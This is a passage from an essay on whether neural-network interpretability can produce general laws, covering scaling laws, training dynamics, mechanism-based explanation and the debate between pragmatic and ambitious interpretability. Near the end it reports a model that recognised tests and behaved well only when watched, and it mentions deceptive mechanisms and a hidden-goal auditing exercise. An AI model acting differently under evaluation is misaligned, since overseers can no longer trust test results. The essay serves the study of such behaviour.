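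Part of the break could also come from measurement. The loss is an average per token, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A passage with a total loss of 100 has an average loss of 1.0 if the tokenizer splits it into 100 tokens, and 1.25 if it splits it into 80. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and generally uses fewer tokens, so without a correction the figures would hide some of the early progress and make the later fall look more sudden. The amount of test text is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, although Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

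Even if the break is real, it is evidence against a trend over time, not against a scaling law. "OpenAI's loss falls by 0.022 a year" sets no conditions on what OpenAI does, so it was liable to fail when OpenAI did something different. A scaling law relates loss to computation within a recipe, and a graph of loss against release date can't show whether that relation changed. Records from other companies would help show whether delays at OpenAI caused the break, because such delays shouldn't produce a break at the same date elsewhere. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December 2026, and it also falls over time.

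Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a publicly available model design and a public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Losses on different collections aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. With 10^19 arithmetic operations for training, better data had the same effect on scores as 12.0 times as much computation, and better model design the same effect as 3.7 times as much. If the two gains multiply, the 2025 recipe of data and model design needs about 1/44 of the computation that the 2019 recipe needed to reach the same scores. A law fitted to the 2019 recipe would therefore have given badly wrong predictions for the 2025 one, even with the right amount of computation.

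Not every new recipe threatens the law equally. If a recipe makes each unit of computation worth k times as much at every scale, the avoidable loss becomes

E = B × (kC)^(−α) = (B × k^(−α)) × C^(−α)

An improvement that multiplies effective computation by the same factor at every scale changes only the constant in front of the scaling law, so researchers have to measure the curve's height again but can keep its slope. Other improvements help more at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new architecture has the same effect as multiplying computation by 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by 4 at 10^25. If this factor grows as a power of computation, C, between those points, it is proportional to about C^0.11. The new curve would then have an exponent about 11% larger, and a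 forecast that used the old exponent would become less accurate as models grew.

The constants in a scaling law therefore depend on the training recipe. The power-law form seems more stable, since it has described the losses of many kinds of network. A scaling law with specific constants is still a real law, of the conditional kind that Sober wanted, but its condition has to include a training recipe that may be out of date within a year.

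### What training conserves

Scaling laws are about the loss and leave out the weights. Some other laws are about the weights themselves, and two weights are enough to show how they work. Take a network that multiplies its input x by a, and then multiplies the result by b:

f(x) = abx

Suppose the right answer is always 2x. The network is perfect whenever ab = 2, so (2, 1), (1, 2) and (4, 0.5) are all perfect solutions. With suitably scaled inputs, the loss is

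L = ½(ab − 2)²

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under gradient flow, the two weights change at the rates

da/dt = −(ab − 2)b

db/dt = −(ab − 2)a

The rate of change of a² − b² is then

2a(da/dt) − 2b(db/dt) = −2(ab − 2)ab + 2(ab − 2)ab = 0

So a² − b² stays constant during training. If the weights start at (√3, 0), it equals 3. Both weights stay positive after the start, and the only positive pair with ab = 2 and a² − b² = 3 is (2, 1), so training ends there. If the weights start at (0, √3), a² − b² equals −3 and training ends at (1, 2).

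Both networks output zero before training and multiply by 2 after it. They are mirror images of each other, so they also give the same answers throughout training, and no test of behaviour could tell them apart. But their weights start out different, and a law keeps them different by making the final weights depend on the accidental starting ones. A researcher can predict the final weights exactly from the starting weights, but can predict only that ab will be 2 from the task alone.

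The law comes from a symmetry. Doubling a and halving b leaves the function unchanged, as does any other pair of changes that cancel out. In physics, Noether's theorem connects symmetries like this to conserved quantities, and Simon and colleagues report that the same principle yields conservation laws for ordinary networks. Neurons that replace negative values with zero have the same rescaling symmetry as the example. Attention heads have another symmetry, because applying the same rotation to both sets of numbers that a head compares doesn't change the result.

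Ordinary training breaks these laws slightly, because its steps aren't infinitely small. In the example, one step of size η changes a² − b² as follows:

new value = (1 − η²(ab − 2)²) × old value

With η = 0.1, the first step from (√3, 0) lowers the difference between the squared weights from 3 to 2.88. The difference settles at about 2.78, and training ends near (1.96, 1.02) instead of (2, 1). The equation predicts the size of this change.

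Weight decay has a much larger effect. If it shrinks each weight at a rate λ, then a² − b² decays to zero as e^(−2λt), and both starts end at almost the same point, with a and b each close to √2. Li and colleagues found that adding weight decay made their one-layer bracket networks stop depending on the seed. The example suggests how a training setting can erase the effect of the start, though two different rules differ much more than (2, 1) and (1, 2) do.

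### A limit set by the step size

The step size also affects which solutions gradient descent can reach. Sharpness measures how strongly the loss curves upwards in the direction where it curves most. Near a minimum, the loss in that direction is roughly ½sθ², where θ is the distance from the minimum and s is the sharpness. One step of gradient descent changes θ to

θ − ηsθ = (1 − ηs)θ

With η = 0.1 and s = 15, each step multiplies θ by −0.5, so the weights overshoot the minimum but end up closer to it each time. With s = 25, each step multiplies θ by −1.5, so they overshoot and end up farther from it each time. The boundary between converging and diverging is s = 2/η, which is 20 here.

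When researchers train a typical network on all the data at every step, its sharpness gradually rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. Simon and colleagues show this for three architectures trained on small photographs with several step sizes. If the loss were a perfect parabola, the weights would oscillate more and more widely once the sharpness passed 2/η. Real losses have a more complicated shape, and the growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness. Researchers understand this balance, called the edge of stability, fairly well, but except in very simple networks, they have no quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises.

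Here an engineer can choose one setting and predict a property of the trained weights, whatever the seed. This property even limits which solution the network can have. In the two-weight network, the sharpness of a perfect solution is a² + b²:

| a, b | Sharpness | Largest stable step size |
|---|---|---|
| √2, √2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 2, 1 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 1, 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 4, 0.5 | 16.25 | 0.12 |

With a step size of 0.45, training can't settle at (2, 1), even though that solution fits the data perfectly. But no step size rules out (2, 1) and allows (1, 2), because the two have the same sharpness. Circuits have the same problem, because renumbering the attention heads in a layer doesn't change the sharpness. No law about sharpness could therefore predict which head will perform induction.

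### Laws about which features form

A few results come closer to what interpretability researchers study, including one about whether a network learns features at all. Simon and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network with 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew a great deal and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied the output by 30 instead, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved.

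Theorists call these two kinds of training rich and lazy. In lazy training, very many tiny changes to the weights add up to a large change in the output, while the network's internal representations stay almost as they were at the random start. Someone looking for features would find three in the first network but none created by training in the second. A single number chosen before training caused this difference, so here a law of training does reach the features.

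Another result predicts the order in which a network learns. It concerns deep linear networks, which leave out the step that replaces negative values with zero. With certain starting weights and uncorrelated inputs, training splits into separate equations, one for each pattern that links inputs to outputs. Each equation works like the two-weight example with a and b equal at the start. If u is the product ab and s is the strength of the pattern (2 in the example), then

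du/dt = 2u(s − u)

When u is tiny, it hardly changes. It then rises quickly and levels off at s. The time it takes to get halfway is

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s)

where u₀ is the starting value. If u₀ is 0.001, a pattern of strength 2 is halfway there at t = 1.9 and a pattern of strength 1 at t = 3.5. The network learns the stronger pattern first, and learns each one fairly suddenly after a long wait. The data decide which patterns there are and in what order they come, so with such starts two seeds would differ only in the exact timing.

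Deep linear networks are a poor substitute for a language model, because all their layers together can compute only what a single layer could. But ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions first, and the circle of months came from the strongest patterns in the data. Laws of this kind describe what a network learns and when, but they don't specify which parts of the network carry out the computation.

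### Building the loss out of skills

The most explicit attempt to connect scaling laws to what networks learn is Eric Michaud's quantization model. It derives the smooth fall in loss from skills that a network either has or lacks:

1. Predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills, or quanta. One might be continuing a numbered list.
2. Some skills are useful more often than others. Rank them by how often they are needed, and suppose that skill number k is needed in a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1).
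3. Networks learn the most useful skills first, so a network with room for n skills has numbers 1 to n.
4. The avoidable loss comes from the missing skills. Adding up their shares from n + 1 onwards gives a total roughly proportional to n^(−α).

If every skill takes up about the same number of weights, n is proportional to the network's size N, and the avoidable loss is proportional to N^(−α), which is the scaling law. With α = 1, for example, the shares are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The missing terms add up to 0.095 for a network with 10 skills, 0.049 for one with 20 and 0.025 for one with 40, so each doubling of the network roughly halves the avoidable loss.

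The same reasoning covers data. Suppose a network has to meet a skill T times to learn it. With D examples, it learns skills down to the one that appears exactly T times, so n is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)) and the avoidable loss to

D^(−α/(α+1))

With α = 1, halving the avoidable loss takes a network twice as large but four times as much data. The model therefore predicts one exponent from the other, and researchers can check this without identifying any skills. However, it doesn't explain where α comes from. It derives the power law in the loss from a power law in the frequencies of the skills, which still needs an explanation.

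Some of the evidence comes from artificial tasks, in which researchers train networks on a mixture of small puzzles whose frequencies follow a power law. The networks learn each puzzle suddenly, but their average loss falls smoothly as a power law. This shows that the explanation works when its assumptions are true, but the researchers built those assumptions into the task.

For language models, they grouped predictions automatically and found groups that shared a recognisable behaviour. These groups might be skills, but a method that sorts predictions into groups will produce groups even if the model's abilities have no clear boundaries between them, much as a sparse autoencoder will produce a dictionary for a random network.

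Studies of training provide more independent evidence. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) followed five training runs and recorded the loss on a million unseen tokens. The loss on a single token often rose or fell suddenly, and these changes were surprisingly consistent across the runs. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) argues that breakthroughs happen throughout training, but that a loss curve hides them because it reduces everything to one number. Its method, POLCA, breaks changes in the loss into parts to find these breakthroughs.

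Both findings are what we would expect from the quantization model, but they don't confirm it, because sudden changes on single tokens could happen without the skills being separate units or having the right frequencies. The rises also fit poorly with the simple form of the model, in which a network keeps every skill it learns. Chang and colleagues found that networks sometimes forget. They describe networks as learning common short sequences of words early in training, then gradually refining the rarer ones, which sounds less like a series of separate steps.

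A second difficulty is that skills may interfere with one another. A language model's loss falls quickly at first, but then the decline slows abruptly. The model's size affects both the loss at which this happens and how much the decline slows. One explanation is that the gradients for different examples come to point in opposite directions, so improving on one example makes the model worse at another. The simple quantization model has no such conflicts, since each new skill removes its own share of the loss.

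If the quantization model turns out to be right, researchers could count how often each skill is useful in a collection of text and predict roughly which skills a network of a given size will have, whatever its seed. They still could not predict the circuits that perform those skills. The networks that add modulo 113 all have the same skill, but networks trained from different seeds use different frequencies to perform it.

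The model could still help predict where chance matters most. Chang and colleagues found that networks learn common tokens earlier and forget them less often, and that predictions of common tokens vary less between training runs. The common features in sparse autoencoders were also the ones that recurred. If circuits follow the same pattern, they should be fairly similar across seeds for common skills and differ most for skills so rare that the network barely has room to learn them. The ten seeds of each Pythia model would be enough for a first test.

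## Can findings accumulate without universal laws?

Biologists know in detail how one nerve cell passes a signal to the next, but they did not derive this from a law about nerve cells. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) argue in *Thinking About Mechanisms* that neurobiologists and molecular biologists explain things by describing mechanisms, and that the traditional idea of a universal law has few if any uses in their fields. If a science can succeed that way, interpretability researchers may be able to build up knowledge too, even though each network's parts are partly an accident of its training.

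### Explaining without a law

A mechanism, in this account, consists of things and what those things do, organised so that they regularly turn a starting condition into a finishing one. Signalling between nerve cells works like this:

1. The first cell releases molecules called neurotransmitters.
2. They drift across the narrow gap between the cells.
3. They bind to receptors on the second cell.
4. The binding changes the second cell's voltage.

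An explanation is incomplete if it leaves out how one stage produces the next, even if the second reliably follows the first. Laws sometimes help explain a stage, as Ohm's law does for the electrical part of signalling. But biologists also explain how proteins bind to regions of DNA, even though no law describes it.

Machamer and colleagues don't regard such regularities as accidents. A biologist who understands how cells make proteins can say what would happen if one letter of the DNA were different, for example that the protein would bind more tightly. They think a law behind the mechanism would add nothing.

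This is convincing about how a single synapse works, but less so about how widely the mechanism occurs, because a mechanism can work the same way every time and still exist in only one species.

### From one species to another

Biologists extend an account of a mechanism to other species by first leaving out its details. Machamer and colleagues call the resulting description a schema, and one example is "DNA makes RNA, and RNA makes protein." The molecules can differ between organisms, so a biologist studying a new species treats the schema as a hypothesis and fills in the details.

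But to be sure that the new species has the same mechanism, the biologist would have to check every step, and would then no longer need the first species as a guide. In 2008 the philosopher Daniel Steel proposed checking only the steps where the two species are likely to differ. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould. The liver turns it into a compound that damages DNA, and an enzyme can then neutralise that compound. Mice have a very active form of the enzyme and resist the poison, whereas rats lack this form and develop liver cancer. Toxicologists can therefore concentrate on that step to find out which animal is the better guide to humans.

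This method depends on knowing where differences are likely. Biologists learn that partly from shared ancestry, which networks don't have unless they were trained from the same base model. Retraining experiments can show where networks are likely to differ. They suggest, for example, that someone studying a new language model should look for heads that perform induction, but shouldn't expect them to be in the same position as in other models.

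### Mechanisms in networks

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that interpretability researchers already look for mechanisms in the philosophers' sense. They also point out that "feature" can mean either something inside the network, such as a direction in activation space, or what that thing represents, such as a curve. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content.

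Distinguishing content from vehicle helps determine which findings carry over from one network to another. If two networks represent sentiment along unrelated directions, the finding about content holds for both, but a finding about the direction one network uses holds only for that network. "Language models have a feature for sentiment" could mean that they represent sentiment or that they represent it in the same way, and the two claims need different evidence.

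Williams and colleagues also object to treating the study of behaviour as inferior to looking inside a network. Careful experiments on unusual inputs can reveal the signature of a particular algorithm. For instance, a few well-chosen sequences were enough to show which rule each bracket network followed. A catalogue that listed each mechanism with its signatures would give researchers a quick first test for a new model, although two mechanisms can share a signature.

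Williams and colleagues' most controversial claim is that a network has no single correct division into parts. They would judge a division by how well it supports prediction and intervention, just as biologists choose whether to study ecosystems, organs, cells or molecules according to what they want to explain, without asking which is the real level. That seems right for one network and one purpose. Accumulating findings is harder, because a group that describes attention heads and a group that describes directions can't combine their results until somebody works out how the two descriptions relate.

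### Must a network be understandable?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard. They hold that a network that generalises already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the computations it performs on its learned representations. They call a researcher's account faithful if it matches those computations layer by layer, not just the network's final answers.

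This goal would be impossible to reach if networks relied on concepts that no human could grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence of a certain kind. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true, but they don't argue that either form is true, and they ask other researchers to prove or refute the principle.

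Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate the claim that all sufficiently large networks learn the same concepts from the weaker claim that people could learn whatever concepts a network has. The principle requires only the weaker claim, so it could hold even if every training run produced a different set of concepts. People could still understand each set once somebody had explained it. Interpretability would then be possible, but each new network might take as much work to understand as the last.

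Contingency does count against the principle in another way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect a good explanation to be short, and suggest that its length should grow more slowly than the number of weights. If it grew with the square root, for example, a network with a hundred times as many weights would need an explanation ten times as long. An accident of training that matters to behaviour makes the explanation longer, because no general rule implies it and the researcher has to state it separately.

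For modular addition, this takes very little information. One network used five of the 56 available frequencies. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five, so 22 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify them. A language model might contain millions of such accidents, and nobody knows how many affect what it does. The principle assumes that the important ones are few, or that people can describe them briefly as a group.

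It isn't clear whether the principle applies to the network that learned to draw a skull by gradient descent. That network looks like a hard case for the principle because changing any of its weights distorted the picture in ways that weren't meaningful. But the principle covers only intelligences "within some explanatory complexity class", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition of that class to future work. Until someone defines it, a defender of the principle could answer any counterexample by placing it outside the class.

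They also argue that networks predict new cases so well that it would be a miracle if their internal structure didn't correspond to structure in the world. Philosophers use the same argument to defend the reality of electrons. This argument gives some reason to expect order inside a successful network, but not the same order in every network, as the modular-addition networks show.

### Five principles for building on a finding

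Even if every network is understandable, separate explanations don't automatically form a body of knowledge. Hu and colleagues say this is partly because researchers draw conclusions that go beyond their evidence, which others can't build on. Neuroscientists made many of the same mistakes earlier, so Hu and colleagues take their five principles largely from that history. Each principle deals with a different gap between an observation and a claim about a mechanism.

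| Question | An example of the gap |
|---|---|
| 1. Is this the right unit to study? | In the prefrontal cortex, the activity of many neurons together still carries information about a task after researchers exclude the neurons that respond to it selectively |
| 2. Does the system use the information? | Researchers can read the category of an object from many visual areas of the brain, but only some of these signals predict how people categorise it |
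| 3. What does the part do? | Silencing one brain region disrupts a zebra finch's song at once, but after permanent damage to the region the song recovers |
| 4. How do the parts depend on one another? | Mice keep a planned movement in mind with both halves of the brain, and either half can restore the other's activity |
| 5. What stays the same elsewhere? | The attention heads in a circuit change during training while the algorithm persists |

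A further principle, which they number zero, underlies the others: every result depends partly on how the researcher measured it.

The third principle has a close parallel in language models. When researchers remove an attention head, later parts of the network often compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. If removing a head has a small effect, that is therefore poor evidence that the head does little. To find out what a head does, Hu and colleagues would first state the operation it is supposed to perform, then predict which later quantities should change and which shouldn't.

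The fourth comes from an experiment on mice that had to wait before moving. Silencing the planning area in one half of the brain disturbed its activity, which soon recovered. When the experimenters silenced both halves, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. Neither result alone would have shown that the two halves back each other up. Studying one attention head at a time could miss heads that back each other up in the same way.

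The fifth principle is the one that would turn findings about single networks into general knowledge. After working out a mechanism, researchers repeat the analysis under other conditions, such as a new seed, task or model size, to see what stays the same. They then return to the first question, what unit to study, because whatever stayed the same, such as an algorithm or a region of activation space, may be a better unit than the heads or features they began with.

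This is a sensible guide to where to look, but it needs a safeguard against descriptions so vague that they hold everywhere, and Hu and colleagues don't say when to stop. One remedy would be to record failures as carefully as successes, and to list the conditions under which each mechanism does and doesn't appear. Such a list would measure what Mitchell calls stability, whether or not the result counts as a law.

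Researchers have begun to build such a record for induction heads. Successive studies have examined how many layers and how long a context the heads need, and how much they contribute to few-shot learning in larger models. Later results narrowed or corrected earlier ones, so findings accumulated without a universal law. Most mechanisms have no comparable record, however, and Hu and colleagues illustrate their principles but do not test whether following them speeds up progress.

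### A collection of examples?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves think the field has too few principles. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they observe that researchers often have no general rule for which circuits a network will contain or how circuits in different contexts are related. They wonder whether listing all of a model's features differs much from naming every beetle species in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

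The comparison to naming beetles is fair for a list of features with one-line descriptions, but less fair for a circuit that somebody has taken apart and tested. A description of a mechanism lets us predict what would happen if a part changed, which a beetle's name doesn't. *Evaluating Explanations* also mentions a kind of generality that needs only one model. Induction heads contribute to many different tasks within the same network, so understanding them once helps with all of them.

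Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, make the harsher charge that more than a decade of work has produced almost no returns. Two of their examples are findings that failed to carry over. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but on a different set of sentences it responded most to something else. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing a circuit in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, but the parts they identified performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

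Hendrycks and Hiscott think we should expect such failures from a complex system. They compare a network to the weather, which meteorologists don't forecast by following molecules, and argue that the network's behaviour comes from countless weak interactions that no short list of parts can capture. They also argue that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. An explanation that short has to leave out the rare cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where safety problems often arise.

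Their strongest point is about rare cases, because an account of what a model usually does gives little assurance about what it will do in a strange situation. The argument from size is weaker, because nobody needs one paragraph that explains an entire model. A mechanic can explain why a car won't start without describing every bolt. Mechanisms also don't have to be small. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists find them at every level from molecules to ecosystems, so looking for them doesn't require starting at the lowest level.

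Hendrycks and Hiscott's recommendations are closer to the fifth principle than their title suggests. They would study patterns of activity across many neurons, and they quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to work at the level with "most invariances" and look for rules that generalise there. On this point, the sceptics and the defenders disagree mainly about which level has the most invariances.

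### Aiming for useful partial results

Late in 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up its ambition of completely reverse-engineering networks. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had earlier succeeded at this kind of work when he worked out how a network adds modulo 113. The team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that progress towards full understanding, including its own, has been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders still leave substantial errors, and networks tend to compensate for missing parts, which makes experiments hard to interpret.

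The team now starts from a practical problem and measures progress on a proxy task, a test on today's models that stands in for the real goal. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, where the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Researchers made a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, which raised the rate to about 8%. They didn't know in any detail how the model recognised tests. Sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did no better than the simple vector.

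Researchers can also use proxy tasks to correct a research programme. The DeepMind team expected classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but found that they mostly didn't. Before running such tests, the team spent months reducing reconstruction error without learning whether the features were useful for anything.

The team argues that when a model is very different from future ones, most facts about it won't be useful later, and the lasting contribution is learning which methods work. It therefore distrusts studies of very small models such as GPT-2 Small, whose quirks may not appear in other models. Someone who thinks a network's parts are largely accidental has good reason to agree, because a method can still work on networks that lack the parts it was first used on.

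But this still requires generalisations. For example, "subtracting a vector made from contrasting prompts suppresses the behaviour" is a claim about networks, and it is useful for the next model only if it holds there. Proxy tasks can show how often it has held so far but not why, so it is hard to foresee when it will stop holding.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gives a similar reply in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A debugger, which shows the program's whole state, can reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao wants knowledge that applies beyond current systems, because future ones will probably be very different. Researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to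 fail.

Gao also disputes that progress has stalled. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of GPT-2 with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Those heads have over 1,500 channels in total, 64 in each, and the circuit left out the layers between them. Gao's group has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

The comparison isn't quite like for like, as Gao acknowledges, because his group trained new models to have few connections. Their work shows that a network can perform such a behaviour with a simple circuit, but an ordinary network may do it in another way, which is a serious limitation for the question of laws. Gao guesses that researchers could extend the technique to existing models. He also hopes that fully understanding a model as small as GPT-1 would reveal recurring motifs that make GPT-2 easier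 to understand. That hope depends on how much different networks share. Training several of his sparse models from different seeds would be a useful test, since simple circuits might also be more repeatable.

One commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding makes sense as a goal, because a capable model absorbs more detail about the world than any person could hold. If the aim is only to answer particular questions reliably, the commenter sees little difference from the pragmatic approach. Gao has no precise definition of full understanding, but he thinks the field can measure progress without one. He reports that every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so there is plenty of room to improve.

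In the comments on the DeepMind post, another commenter objects to choosing research by its expected use within ten years, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Others reply that most progress comes from small improvements. Both points are probably true, so the field has reason to support both kinds of work. The two camps' goals are also closer than their names suggest. The DeepMind team says that ambitious work should continue as one bet among several, and would welcome any complex method that succeeded on a practical task.

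### What a catalogue is good for

The field may never get beyond a catalogue of the mechanisms researchers have found, the models they found them in and the tests each mechanism passed. The usefulness of that catalogue would depend on which model someone wants to know about.

A catalogue of mechanisms would be most useful for a model that is already in it. The weights of a released model stay fixed unless someone trains it further, so its entry doesn't go out of date, and millions of people may use the same model. If the model starts making a certain kind of mistake, engineers can look up the mechanisms involved, change one and check whether the mistake disappears. They can do this whether or not another training run would have produced the same mechanisms. Similarly, a surgeon needs to know where a patient's arteries run, even if they run differently in other people.

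For the next model, a catalogue suggests where to look. Checking for a known mechanism is much easier than discovering it, as the repeated-sequence test for induction heads shows. Past cases also give a rough idea of the chance of success. If a mechanism has appeared in all k models examined, and every possible frequency was equally likely beforehand, the probability of finding it in the next one is

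(k + 1)/(k + 2)

For the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues found in four image classifiers, this gives 5/6, or 83%. But the formula assumes that the next model is a random draw from the same population as the others, and a model with a new architecture or training method isn't. The catalogue alone isn't enough to work out how far to lower the figure, because that would require a generalisation about what makes the mechanism form.

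For the same reason, a catalogue can't show what an unexamined model contains. Failing to find a listed mechanism doesn't rule out an unlisted one that does the same job, as the clock and pizza networks illustrate. This limitation is most serious when someone needs to know that a mechanism is absent. A company might want to show that its new model has no mechanism for deceiving its testers. Even checking the model against a complete list of the deceptive mechanisms in every earlier model would give only weak evidence of that, since training could have produced a new one.

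Methods can partly fill the gap. The DeepMind team describes an exercise in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Sparse autoencoders have helped with this kind of task. The investigators had to examine the internals of that particular model, but they didn't need a catalogue entry for the goal or a law that predicted it.
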